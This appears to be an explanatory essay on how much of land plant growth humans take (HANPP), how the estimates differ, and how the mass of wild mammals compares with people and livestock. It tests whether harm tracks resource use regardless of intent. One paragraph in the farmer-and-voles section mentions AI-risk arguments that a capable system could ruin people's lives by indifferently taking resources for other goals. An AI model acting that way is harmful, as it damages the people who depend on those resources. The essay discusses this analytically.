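# Human appropriation of biosphere productivity and whether harm follows resource use

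## Plant growth, resource use and the claim about harm

People harvest, graze, burn or displace a large share of what land plants grow each year. Ecologists have tried to measure this share, called the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), since the 1970s. The measurements are relevant to farming, forestry, climate policy and conservation. They also serve as evidence for the much more general claim that an agent powerful enough to take resources on a large scale harms those around it in proportion to what it takes, whatever it intends. Testing that claim requires some ecology, because "resources" can mean several quantities that do not always rise and fall together.

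### Plant growth as a yearly income

A plant uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into energy-rich compounds. It burns some of these to stay alive and builds leaves, wood, roots and seeds from the rest. Net primary production (NPP) is the plant matter that photosynthesis adds in a year after subtracting the plants' own respiration. Ecologists usually measure it in tonnes of carbon. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, describe NPP as the energy supply of all heterotrophs, the animals, fungi and many microbes that must take in organic matter because they cannot make their own. A vole eats grass, an owl eats the vole, and soil fungi and bacteria eat what they leave. Apart from a few microbes that draw energy from minerals, everything on land that is not a plant depends on NPP.

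*Bioenergy* (Haberl, Erb and colleagues, 2013) puts net primary production on land at about 56 billion tonnes of carbon a year, give or take 15 percent. Roughly 30 billion tonnes of that grows above ground, with an energy content of about 1,100 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). For comparison, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Of the 1,100 exajoules, people harvested about 230 as food, animal feed, fibre and fuel, and destroyed about 70 more in plant parts left on the field and vegetation burned. About 800 remained, nearly half of it in forests.

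Researchers measure how much people take by starting from potential NPP, the amount that natural vegetation would produce today if nobody used the land, and subtracting what remains in ecosystems after land conversion and harvest. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and estimates potential NPP at 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon for 2020, of which people appropriated 19 percent.

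Net primary production (NPP) on land changes slowly. In the satellite-based series that Haberl and colleagues used for their bioenergy estimate, it stayed near 54 billion tonnes for thirty years and varied by less than 2 percent from one year to the next, even though farmers added irrigation and fertiliser over the period. Computer models of vegetation tend to show a rise, about 7 percent between 1980 and 2005 in one widely used model, mostly because extra carbon dioxide feeds plant growth. In either case, the total grows little in response to demand, and the grain that people eat is unavailable to other species. Peter Vitousek and colleagues, who brought the subject to wide attention in 1986, wrote that other species "must use the leftovers", in a passage that Haberl and colleagues quote.

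### Flows, stocks and throughput

NPP is a flow, an amount per year, while biomass is a stock, the total mass of a group of living things at one moment. A large flow can go with a small stock. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that living things on land hold about 470 billion tonnes of carbon and those in the sea about 6 billion, although the yearly growth of land plants roughly equals that of algae and other producers in the sea. The stocks differ because new matter lasts longer on land. When a stock is steady, its size equals the yearly flow multiplied by the average time that matter stays in it. Land plants hold about 450 billion tonnes and add some 56 billion a year, so carbon stays in them for about eight years on average, longer in trunks and less in leaves. The sea's producers hold about 1 billion tonnes and turn it over in days.

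Human land use has reduced the stock of plant matter much more than the flow, NPP. *Unexpectedly large impact of forest management and grazing on global vegetation biomass* (Erb, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) compares seven maps of the plant matter now standing on land with six reconstructions of what would stand there without land use. The averages were 450 and 916 billion tonnes of carbon, so land use has removed about half the stock. It has lowered NPP by only about 10 percent. The rest of the loss occurs because carbon now stays in vegetation for about half as long, since farmers and foresters replace old trees with crops, grass and young trees. (Nine tenths of the flow times half the residence time gives 45 percent of the original stock, close to the 49 percent given by the averages.) A wheat field can grow as much in a year as the forest it replaced, but the wheat is gone by autumn.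 In Future Earth's *How much carbon does the planet's vegetation hold?*, Karl-Heinz Erb says the forest takes hundreds of years to grow back.

Excluding harvests, people have reduced the world's yearly plant growth by about a tenth and the total mass of its living plants by about half, so the answer to how much they have taken depends on which is measured. Lost growth may matter more to an animal that eats grass, while one that nests in old hollow trees depends on plant mass that has built up over time.

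Economists and ecologists also use the term throughput for the energy and materials that an agent or an economy takes in, uses and discards per year. Like plant growth, throughput is a flow, but it is measured at the boundary of the economy. The 600 exajoules of 2025 are throughput, and 86 percent of them came from fossil fuels. A power station that burns coal adds to throughput without directly affecting this year's plant growth. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Farmers in agrarian societies had to harvest far more energy than they put in, usually at least five times as much, because everybody lived on the harvest. Haberl and colleagues point out that industrial farmers can put in more energy than they harvest, because fossil fuels make up the difference through machinery and fertiliser. Higher yields let these farmers grow the same food on less land, so they take less from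 the ecosystem per tonne of grain while their throughput goes up.

### The farmer and the voles

A farmer who clears a meadow to plant wheat can harm the voles that live there without hating them. The plough breaks open their burrows, the long grass that hid them from owls disappears, and from then on trucks haul away much of what the field grows. If the field is ploughed on the same day in the same way, the voles fare the same whether the farmer is fond of them or has never thought about them.

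The voles are bystanders because the farmer's activity affects them, but they are neither its target nor its beneficiaries. They would become a target if the farmer laid poison for them. Cattle are not bystanders either, since the farmer raises them on purpose. A farmer is indifferent to the voles if their welfare has no weight in the farmer's decisions, for or against. Indifference differs from both cruelty and ignorance. A farmer who would gladly have waited a month if told about the nests was not indifferent, though the young voles may still die.

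Writers on AI risk generalise from cases like this to machines. They argue that a capable enough system would find uses for the land, energy and matter that people depend on, and could ruin people's lives without ill will, by pursuing some other goal. They treat humanity as an optimizer, meaning anything whose actions push the world towards some outcome. This is an analogy, since eight billion people do not share one goal.

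### Two factors

One can write the claim as a product:

harm = resources taken × harm per unit

Harm per unit is the damage done to bystanders for each unit of resource. In a well-known precedent for this formula, Daily and Ehrlich (1992) express a population's environmental impact as its size, times its consumption per person, times the environmental damage its technologies cause in supplying each unit of consumption. The product of the first two terms is total consumption, which corresponds to resources taken, and the third term is a harm per unit.

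The formula is true by definition, because harm per unit is total harm divided by resources taken. How total harm changes with resource use therefore depends on how harm per unit changes as an agent takes more. If harm per unit stays constant, total harm is proportional to resources taken, as the general claim has it. If an agent takes 10 percent more and does 10 percent less harm per unit, total harm hardly changes (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). If harm per unit rises as the agent takes more, perhaps because the last patch of meadow shelters the last voles, total harm grows faster than resource use.

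Intentions can change either factor. A farmer who cares about voles might leave a third of the meadow unploughed, which lowers the resources taken, or might keep the hedges and plough the whole meadow only after the young have left the nest, which lowers the harm per unit. So "whatever it intends" follows from the formula only with a further premise, that in practice intentions do not change either factor very much. One argument for that premise is that sparing bystanders usually means giving something up. The unploughed third grows no wheat, and a neighbour who ploughs everything can sell for less. How often that disadvantage outweighs the intention is an empirical question.

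The two factors also interact, so it is easy to credit an agent with improving one and overlook what happened to the other. Haberl and colleagues describe how countries have held down their appropriation of plant growth while their harvests rose. They did it largely through irrigation, heavy use of fertiliser and pesticides, and more uniform landscapes, which damaged soils, groundwater and wildlife. These countries took less plant growth per tonne of food, but each unit they took may well have done more harm.

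### Three readings of the claim

People who say that harm follows resource use may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

1. Other things equal, more capture means more harm.
2. Capture predicts harm better than intentions do.
3. Near-total capture is ruinous whatever the intention.

The other-things-equal claim is the most modest, since it says only that harm per unit is above zero. If two farmers work in the same way and one ploughs twice as much meadow, that farmer destroys the homes of more voles. The claim has exceptions, although it seems to follow almost arithmetically from the fact that plants' total growth is nearly fixed. On the maps that Haberl and colleagues reproduce, some irrigated drylands have more plant matter left after the harvest than natural vegetation would have produced. Farming this land yields a crop and still leaves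 a larger supply of food behind, though the irrigation may harm those who use the river downstream.

Whether capture predicts harm better than intentions do depends on how much agents differ in the amount they take and in the harm they do per unit. If they differ a thousandfold in the amount and only threefold in harm per unit, someone who knows how much each agent takes can rank nearly all of them by harm without knowing their intentions. If those numbers were reversed, the amount taken would be a poor predictor. A fair test therefore needs cases in which agents took similar amounts with different intentions, and cases in which they took different amounts with similar intentions. Intentions are hard to observe, so researchers have to use proxies such as laws, treaties and conservation budgets, and a poor proxy will make intentions look less predictive than they are.

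A government's intentions can affect wildlife even when they do not improve a prediction based on capture. For example, when a government deliberately sets aside a national park, the park lowers the country's capture. In a comparison of countries, capture might then predict the loss of wildlife very well, and the government's intention would seem to add nothing because its effect is already included in the capture figure.

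In the extreme case, where one agent takes almost all the plant growth in a region, the animals there starve, however the agent feels about them. Donella Meadows, the environmental scientist, asked in a newspaper column what an economy at 100 percent of NPP would look like. Some ecologists suggested England or Holland, where people manage nearly every inch. Others replied that these countries import grain, wood and paper from places that live below their own limit, which the world as a whole cannot do, and that the Sahel or Bangladesh might be better examples. Meadows expected the survivors to be species that live with people or off them, such as housecats, coyotes, chickens, pigeons, wheat, thistles and fleas. Daily and Ehrlich feared for people too. They calculated that projected population growth alone could double the human share, then about 40 percent on a broad definition, and that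 many ecosystems people depend on would not survive the increase.

An agent's intentions still affect who is harmed, because an agent that captures plant growth can pass it on to whomever it chooses. According to figures in Haberl and colleagues, about 60 percent of the plant matter that people harvested and used around the year 2000 went to feed animals, while only 14 percent went directly to people as plant-based food. Cattle are numerous because of human appropriation. The claim is therefore defensible only in a narrower form, that near-total capture ruins those for whom the captor does not deliberately provide. Bystanders of an indifferent agent would still be ruined, because it does not deliberately provide for them.

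### What counts as harm

None of these readings can be tested until someone decides what to count, and the candidates do not agree with one another.

One can count animals. Clearing a meadow kills some voles at once, and after that the field supports fewer voles every year. The deaths clearly harm the voles that die. But most of the reduction in numbers comes from later voles never existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms anyone. A headcount also gives great weight to very small creatures. According to Bar-On and colleagues, nematodes, tiny worms that live mostly in soil and sediment, outnumber all other animals but make up only about 1 percent of animal biomass. Measuring animals by weight instead would therefore give nematodes very little importance.

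Harm can be measured by counting lost species. This measure responds late, because a species can lose nine tenths of its members and still be on the list, and the losses it records are irreversible. For wild mammals, species counts and total mass place much of the harm at different times. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold under human influence, though they call this a crude first step because nobody can measure the prehuman world. Hunting at sea, which peaked in the industrial era, accounts for a large part of that decline. But around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and human activity contributed to these extinctions. Much of this happened before anyone farmed. The people involved used a minute fraction of the world's plant growth, so by a count of lost species,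 their harm per unit of resource was enormous and far greater than that of modern farmers.

If harm is measured by human deaths, it may fall as resource use rises. Over the past 75 years, world energy demand has grown sixfold and average life expectancy has risen from 47 to 74 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). These figures do not refute the claim about bystanders, because most of the people in that average benefit from the energy, through hospitals, clean water and fertiliser among other things. The world average can rise for decades while lives get shorter among people who bear the burdens of others' resource use and share little of the gain, such as villagers whose valley an engineer floods for a dam that powers a distant city. Testing the claim on humans therefore requires looking at these people separately.

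## Estimates of how much plant growth humans take

The amount taken is the easier of the formula's two factors to measure. Ecologists have an established way of accounting for plant growth on land, but their estimates of how much humans take differ by several billion tonnes of carbon a year. Most of the difference comes from a few choices about what to count and what to compare it with.

### How the accounts work

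Besides potential and remaining NPP, researchers estimate actual NPP, which is what the plants now on the land produce. This lets them split HANPP into two parts:

conversion loss = potential NPP − actual NPP

harvest = actual NPP − remaining NPP

The loss from land conversion is potential minus actual NPP, and the harvest is actual minus remaining NPP, so HANPP, their sum, is potential minus remaining NPP. Suppose natural vegetation on a plot would add 100 tonnes of carbon a year. A farmer clears it and sows wheat, which adds only 80 tonnes, so the conversion loses 20. If the farmer then harvests 60 tonnes, 20 remain, and HANPP is 80 percent of potential NPP.

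Harvest here includes the grain and timber that people carry away, as well as straw, losses in the field and the parts of a plant that die when someone cuts it. When a logger fells a tree for its trunk, the roots, branches, leaves and some of the undergrowth also die, and all of this counts as harvest.

Researchers estimate the crop and wood harvest from the production statistics that governments report to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, multiplying the tonnages by factors for residues, roots and losses. Grass is harder to estimate because animals harvest it themselves. Matej and colleagues estimate how much feed a country's livestock need, subtract the feed crops and crop residues that farmers give them, and assume that the animals graze the rest. For India, this estimate was higher than the pastures in the accounts could supply even at the heaviest grazing allowed,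 so the researchers increased the assumed growth of some pastures by up to three times.

Estimates of conversion loss depend on a computer model, because the vegetation that potential NPP describes is mostly gone from the land people use. Modellers simulate how plants would grow there under the recorded climate. They can check the results only in places that people have hardly touched.

### The accounts for 2020

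Matej and colleagues break their total down by land use. The amounts below are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Land use | Potential NPP | Conversion loss | Harvest | HANPP | Share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 8.65 | −0.86 | 6.78 | 5.92 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 23.06 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 3.44 | 15% |
| Forestry | 14.51 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 11% |
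| Built-up land | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 83% |
| Wilderness | 15.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All land | 62.35 | 1.39 | 10.34 | 11.73 | 19% |

People harvested or killed 10.34 billion tonnes, and converting land lowered growth by a further 1.39 billion. The total, 11.73 billion tonnes, is the 19 percent of potential NPP given earlier. Half of it came from cropland, which covers only 12 percent of the land. Grazing land covers three times that area and contributed 29 percent. About a quarter of all potential growth is in wilderness, where the method counts nothing as taken. People took 25 percent of the potential growth on the land they use.

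Some entries in the accounts are assumptions. For built-up land, Matej and colleagues assume that buildings and roads remove two thirds of potential growth and that people harvest another sixth, for example by mowing lawns and cutting trees. For forestry, they assume that a managed forest grows as fast as a natural one. If a company replaces an old forest with a young plantation, the accounts therefore include only the wood it cuts.

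The shares vary a good deal between regions. People took 36 percent of potential NPP in Europe, 30 percent in Asia and 20 percent in Africa, against 14 percent in both North America and Latin America and 13 percent in Russia and Central Asia. (The six regions add up to the whole land surface, so some are wider than their names.)

### Why cropland can grow more and still leave little

The negative conversion loss on cropland means that plants there grew more than natural vegetation would have. For every 100 tonnes of potential growth, the world's cropland produced 110. Farmers harvested 78 tonnes and 32 remained, so HANPP was 68 percent of potential growth even though the land had become more productive.

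A field usually grows less than the vegetation it replaced, because crops have a short growing season and one or two species cannot use sunlight, water and soil as fully as a mixture of wild ones (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013, *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*). Irrigation and heavy fertiliser use can more than make up for this, as they did early on in the Nile delta and the Netherlands. Farmers in some places also grow two or more crops a year on the same field.

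In the 2020 accounts, cropland produced more plant growth than natural vegetation would have in Asia, but less in Africa. Crops and other plants on Asia's cropland produced 4.0 billion tonnes, compared with a natural potential of 2.8 billion. Farmers harvested 3.0 billion tonnes, which also exceeded that potential. Africa's cropland had a potential of 1.9 billion tonnes but produced only 1.4 billion, of which farmers harvested 0.8 billion. Asian farmers harvested about two and a half times as much per square kilometre as African farmers, but the growth they left behind was a larger share of the potential, 37 percent compared with 28 percent.

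So higher yields need not leave less plant growth for other organisms, but over the long run they did not leave more either. According to Krausmann and colleagues, conversion loss on the world's cropland fell from 49 percent of potential NPP in 1910 to 21 percent in 2005, while the harvest rose from 41 to 69 percent. Loss and harvest together came to 90 percent in both years, so although farmers recovered most of the lost growth, they harvested all that they recovered.

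### Estimates since 1986

Vitousek and colleagues (1986) gave more than one definition of what people take, and later writers have cited different figures. Daily and Ehrlich used a figure of about 40 percent, based on a broad definition. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* attributes a figure of 33 percent to the 1986 paper.

A broad definition can count everything that grows on land under human control as taken, even if no one harvests it. In 2020, harvest alone was 17 percent of potential NPP, and harvest plus conversion loss was 19 percent. Also counting the growth that remains on cropland and built-up land, because people decide what lives there, raises the share to 23 percent. Counting all growth on land that people use in any way gives 76 percent. Each figure is correct under its own definition, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone which definition was used.

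After 1986, researchers made further estimates for the 1980s and the year 2000. Krausmann and colleagues then applied one method to the period from 1910 to 2005, using data for up to 161 countries at nine points in time. HANPP rose from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 13 percent of potential NPP, to 14.8 billion tonnes, or 25 percent. Population and economic output grew much faster. Many countries had no usable statistics for 1910 and 1930, so the team extrapolated from those that did. Varying the assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation gave increases in HANPP of 99 to 129 percent over the period, so the doubling does not depend on one uncertain input.

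Farming and grazing accounted for about 85 percent of HANPP throughout, but trends differed by region. In Asia, Africa and Latin America, the share of potential NPP doubled or tripled. In the Western industrial countries, it rose from 18 percent to 23 percent in the 1980s and then stayed there. The former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe followed a similar course until 1990, when their system of farming collapsed. By 2005 their share had dropped from 22 to 16 percent, which is one of the largest declines in the record but was not intended to protect wildlife.

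Kastner and colleagues later mapped the years from 1910 to 2010 in more detail. BOKU's *Read about spatial patterns of global land-use intensification in the 20th century* (2021) summarises their finding that more intensive land use was the most important driver of HANPP worldwide, and that its role grew over time in every type of ecosystem. An estimate of human pressure based only on how much land people occupy would therefore miss much of the increase.

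Krausmann and colleagues also projected that HANPP would reach 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if past gains in efficiency continued. If energy crops supplied an additional 250 exajoules a year, the upper end of what climate researchers had considered, the share would rise to 44 percent, even with continued gains in crop yields.

### Why the totals disagree

Krausmann and colleagues estimate 14.8 billion tonnes for 2005, and Matej and colleagues estimate 11.7 billion for 2020. World farm output rose considerably between those years, so the lower figure is very unlikely to mean that people took less.

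The two teams report nearly the same harvest, 10.4 billion tonnes in 2005 (70 percent of that year's total) and 10.3 billion in 2020. The match is partly a coincidence, because the teams count differently. Krausmann and colleagues include plants that die in fires people cause, while Matej and colleagues leave fire out. Matej and colleagues also assume that cattle eat less. Researchers can estimate how much a herd eats as if the animals were dairy cows or as if they were beef cattle. Earlier studies used the higher of the two estimates, and Matej and colleagues use the lower. Bigger crops in 2020 roughly offset both changes.

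Nearly the whole gap is in conversion loss, which was 4.4 billion tonnes in the older accounts and is 1.4 billion in the newer ones. Cropland explains most of that, since Krausmann and colleagues have it losing 1.6 billion tonnes of growth in 2005, while Matej and colleagues have it gaining 0.9 billion in 2020. It helps to put both on the same scale:

| Per 100 tonnes of potential NPP on cropland | Growth | Harvest | Remaining |
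|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 (Krausmann and colleagues) | 51 | 41 | 10 |
| 2005 (Krausmann and colleagues) | 79 | 69 | 10 |
| 2020 (Matej and colleagues) | 110 | 78 | 32 |

Between 2005 and 2020, the harvest rises by 9 tonnes and growth by 31 tonnes. The two teams probably differ in how they estimate plants that grow on cropland but are never harvested, such as weeds, crops eaten by insects and whatever grows on fallow land. Taken literally, the figures would mean that the amount of plant matter farmers leave on their fields tripled in those fifteen years, after not changing for the previous ninety-five. If only 10 percent of potential growth had remained on cropland in 2020, as it did earlier, the headline HANPP figure would be 13.6 billion tonnes, or 22 percent.

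The choice of vegetation model affects the tonnage more than the percentage. Matej and colleagues report that model estimates of potential NPP in 2000 range from 59.8 to 78.2 billion tonnes, although most are about 60 billion. Their own accounts use the model at the low end. If the highest model is right and adds the same proportion of growth everywhere, harvest stays the same because it comes from farm statistics, but conversion loss rises because the natural vegetation that people replaced would have grown more. By a rough calculation, HANPP in 2020 then rises from 11.7 to about 15 billion tonnes. Potential NPP, the total it is compared with, rises too, so the share stays at about 19 percent.

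This also means that a numerator from one model and a denominator from another can give a misleading percentage.

### The planetary boundary and the fall from 30 to 21 percent

The most widely publicised figure for HANPP comes from work on planetary boundaries, which are limits on nine processes that keep the Earth roughly as it has been for the past 12,000 years (the Holocene). The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reports every year on how far people have altered each process. It uses HANPP as one of its measures for the living world, with a provisional boundary at 10 percent and a high-risk line at 20 percent.

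*Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) puts HANPP at 30 percent. The next edition, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026), came out in September 2026 with an interactive companion by the design group Globaïa. The companion puts HANPP at 21 percent, as does Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026). According to the companion's front page (Globaïa, *Planetary Health Check 2026*, 2026), every reading comes from the report's 2026 dataset, so Globaïa did not produce the new figure itself.

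Human activity cannot have changed enough in a year to lower the share from 30 to 21 percent. Both percentages are shares of plant growth in the Holocene, before people altered the climate, which *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives as 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The drop would mean taking 5 billion tonnes less, about half of everything people harvested or killed in 2020. Globaïa describes the measure as still getting worse.

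The figure probably changed because it is now based on different data. Sakschewski and colleagues took the 30 percent in the 2025 edition from a 2023 paper by Katherine Richardson and colleagues. They mentioned newer datasets with different values but wanted to evaluate them before changing the figure. The new figure fits the accounts of Matej and colleagues well, since their 11.73 billion tonnes is 21.3 percent of the Holocene baseline of 55 billion tonnes. If this explanation is right, the baseline stayed the same and the estimate of what people take was replaced.

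The arithmetic does not establish where the new reading came from, because simulations by Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025) could have produced the same figure. In *Breaching planetary boundaries*, they used a different vegetation model to map HANPP for every year since 1600, and several of them also work on the Planetary Health Check.

Whether humanity is above or below the high-risk line depends on the baseline. The same 11.73 billion tonnes are 21 percent of Holocene plant growth but 19 percent of what natural vegetation would produce today, because potential growth has risen, mainly through the extra carbon dioxide in the air. With today's potential as the baseline, people could take the same amount every year and their share would still shrink as plants grew faster. A fixed baseline avoids this, and it suits a framework for measuring how far the Earth has moved from its Holocene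 state.

The rise in plant growth matters to animals that live on what people leave. The percentages in Krausmann and colleagues imply a potential NPP of about 53 billion tonnes in 1910 and 59 billion in 2005. After subtracting HANPP, about 46 billion tonnes remained in 1910 and 44 billion in 2005. People doubled their take, but the supply left for other organisms fell by only a few percent. The website Reducing Suffering concludes from the same team's graph that actual plant growth in 2005 was slightly higher than natural vegetation would have produced in 1910. These comparisons depend on the model's estimate of how strongly plants respond to carbon dioxide. If the estimate is right, people accidentally offset most of the increase in their take by burning fossil fuels, though the extra growth did not necessarily occur where they had taken the most.

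Estimates for the present or recent past thus run from 19 to 30 percent. Ten years ago, "a quarter or more" was a fair summary of the share of land plant growth that people take. It now describes the upper part of the range, and "about a fifth" is closer to the newest accounts. Anyone can defend the higher figure by counting fires or by assuming that less remains on cropland, but has to state that choice.

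### Plant growth as power

Converting tonnes of carbon into energy allows plant growth to be compared with fuel and electricity. Each year's above-ground plant growth contains 30 billion tonnes of carbon and about 1,100 exajoules of energy, or 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At that rate, the potential NPP of 62.35 billion tonnes holds about 2,300 exajoules a year, an average of 73 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). HANPP is about 430 exajoules a year, or 14 terawatts, which leaves 59 terawatts.

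People now get more power from fuels and other energy sources, about 600 exajoules a year or 19 terawatts, than they take from the growth of land plants. Their bodies need far less than either, about 0.8 terawatts of food for eight billion people at roughly 100 watts each.

Only part of the 14 terawatts flows to people. About 12 are harvest in the wide sense, which includes roots and branches that nobody uses. The rest is growth that never happened. When a rancher clears forest for poor pasture, for example, much of the energy that the forest would have captured reaches neither the rancher nor anyone else. HANPP therefore combines what people gain with what they merely prevent or destroy. This matters for the claim about harm because an agent that was only slightly more careful could prevent and destroy less without gaining any less.

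### What the accounts leave out

Appropriation is a measure of energy, and nobody can tell from the total what happens to an animal that loses food. Some of the energy counted as taken still feeds beetles, fungi and bacteria, which eat the stubble that farmers plough in and the stumps and branches that loggers leave behind. Energy counted as remaining may be useless to the animals that used to live there, since a woodpecker that fed on beetles in dead trees cannot live on the weeds between rows of maize.

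Adding regions together also hides some of the losses. In the 2020 accounts, the extra growth on Asia's cropland came to 1.2 billion tonnes and the growth lost on Africa's came to 0.5 billion. The world total subtracts the gain from the loss, although extra crops in Asia do not feed animals in Africa. The net conversion loss of 1.39 billion tonnes is therefore lower than the combined losses in the places where growth declined.

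People affect wildlife in some ways that hardly involve plant growth. Poaching the last elephants in a forest or bringing rats to an island by ship adds almost nothing to HANPP. Spraying insecticide may even lower HANPP if it lets farmers get the same harvest from less land. The percentages above also cover only land, so fishing can empty a stretch of sea without changing them.

Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that HANPP measures pressure on ecosystems but does not capture changes in vegetation structure or in the cycles of water, carbon and nitrogen. Researchers at the Potsdam Institute developed EcoRisk to measure these changes. It uses simulations to estimate how far an ecosystem has shifted from its pre-industrial state, and it shows degradation in deserts and polar regions, where people take almost no plant growth. Stenzel and colleagues used HANPP and EcoRisk to set local limits,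 which they chose by comparison with independent indicators of how intact ecosystems are. They found that 60 percent of the land is beyond its local limit and 38 percent is already at high risk.

People have exceeded the provisional planetary boundary of 10 percent for over a century. That boundary was based partly on the decline seen in ecosystems at present levels of appropriation, so exceeding it is not independent evidence that appropriation caused the decline. Testing whether it did requires measuring the animals and plants themselves.

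## The weight of humans, livestock and wild mammals

Researchers know the total mass of wild mammals better than that of most other wild animals, although nobody has counted most mammal species. The most widely cited figures come from Ron Milo's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. In 2018, Bar-On and colleagues estimated that livestock contained about 100 million tonnes of carbon, people 60 million and wild mammals 7 million. Wild mammals therefore made up about 4 percent of total mammal mass.

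That percentage was a small part of a census of all life. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) made the first estimate focused on wild mammals, and *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) extended the totals into the past. Both papers give live weight, which includes water. Carbon is about a sixth of live weight, so the 7 million tonnes of carbon from 2018 correspond to about 42 million tonnes of living animals, compared with about 60 million in the newer estimate. The papers share authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

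### How researchers weigh the world's mammals

The total weight of humans is easy to estimate. The 2023 census multiplies the world's population by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included, which gives about 390 million tonnes. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) uses 54 kilograms and gets 430 million, give or take 20 million. For livestock, researchers multiply the United Nations' herd figures by typical weights in each region. The weight of dogs is harder to estimate. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), the census uses a figure of about a billion dogs at 22 kilograms each, while commonly cited counts range from 700 to 900 million.

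For a wild land species, the calculation is:

total mass = animals per square kilometre × area of range × average body mass

Greenspoon and colleagues found worldwide population counts for 392 species of wild land mammals. They took 382 of these counts from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of threatened species, and searched elsewhere for ten more species that they expected to add heavily to the total weight. The 392 are only 6 percent of land mammal species, but they weigh 12 million tonnes, over half of the team's final estimate for all wild land mammals.

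For another 4,413 species, the team estimated populations with a statistical model trained on the species that had been counted. The model predicts a species' population density from its body mass, range size, place in the food chain, taxonomic group and risk of extinction. The researchers multiplied each predicted density by the area of the species' range, excluding unsuitable habitat. They assumed that 40 percent of animals are young and weigh half as much as adults, so the average animal weighs 80 percent as much as an adult. These species added 10 million tonnes. The team left out about 1,500 other species that had no usable range data, judging them too rare to matter.

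To test the model, they repeatedly withheld a tenth of the counted species and compared its predictions for those species with the counts. The predictions were typically off by a factor of five or six. For mammals under a kilogram, they used a version without range size, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of ten.

Errors that large do not cancel out. Suppose the model predicts 10 animals per square kilometre for each of two species, but one really has 50 and the other has 2. Both predictions are wrong by a factor of five, yet the true average is 26, not 10. The researchers therefore scaled every prediction up. With their published error figures, their formula multiplies a raw prediction by about 4 for larger species and about 14 for those under a kilogram. Much of the 10 million tonnes thus comes from this correction, which is right only if the model overestimates and underestimates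 by similar ratios.

James Clark, an ecologist at Duke University, welcomes the attempt at a census but expects "massive" errors and doubts that they average out. In *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, Clark (2023) points out that the counts are weak. Surveys of African savanna elephants come from parks and reserves and mix aerial counts, dung counts and guesses, and the IUCN warns against treating the results as concrete estimates. White-tailed deer, which have the largest total mass of any wild land species in the census, avoid the places and times in which people look for them. Camera traps record how active such animals are but usually can't give their number per square kilometre.

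### What mammals weigh today

The 2023 census gives these totals in millions of tonnes, with 95 percent ranges for wild mammals:

| Group | Mass | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 420 | – |
| People | 390 | – |
| Other livestock | 210 | – |
| Dogs and cats | 22 | – |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 20–80 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 13–38 |

Wild mammals make up about 5 percent of the total. Their share would be 3 percent if the estimates for land and marine mammals were both at the bottom of their ranges, and 10 percent if both were at the top. Clark's objections could widen those limits but could hardly reverse the comparison, because wild mammals would have to weigh more than fifteen times the best estimate to match people and domestic mammals combined. Domestic pigs weigh about as much as all marine mammals together, and dogs about as much as all wild land mammals.

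Ten species account for about 40 percent of the mass of wild land mammals. White-tailed deer have the largest total mass, at 2.7 million tonnes, followed by wild boar at 1.9 million and African savanna elephants at 1.3 million. Baleen whales make up more than half of the mass of wild marine mammals. Counts cover a larger share of marine mammal species than of land mammal species. They exist for 72 of the 121 marine species, and partial counts exist for another 23.

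Estimates of livestock mass also differ, although farmers and governments count the animals. *Circling the drain* puts the total mass of vertebrates in 2015 at 1,850 million tonnes, with domesticated animals making up 76 percent. That would be about 1,400 million tonnes of domesticated animals, twice the figure in the census, and the total mass of poultry is much too small to explain the gap. Wild animals make up a very small share in both estimates.

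### Changes since 1850

Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes today and gives the marine figures below. The figures for people and wild land mammals come from Pinnock's *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* (2025), which reports on the same study. The figure for domestic mammals is the combined total minus the weight of people.

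| Millions of tonnes | 1850 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 420 |
| Domestic mammals | 150 | 680 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |

(The two wild groups add up to 180 million tonnes in 1850 because of rounding.)

The early figures for wild land mammals rest on very little data, because the team found historical population estimates for only 37 large species. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that the team assumed the mass of the other species had not changed since 1850. The whole estimated loss on land therefore comes from the 37. African elephants alone weighed about 20 million tonnes in 1850, while all elephants now weigh less than 2 million, so African elephants account for more than half of the estimated loss. If smaller mammals also declined, the real loss was greater.

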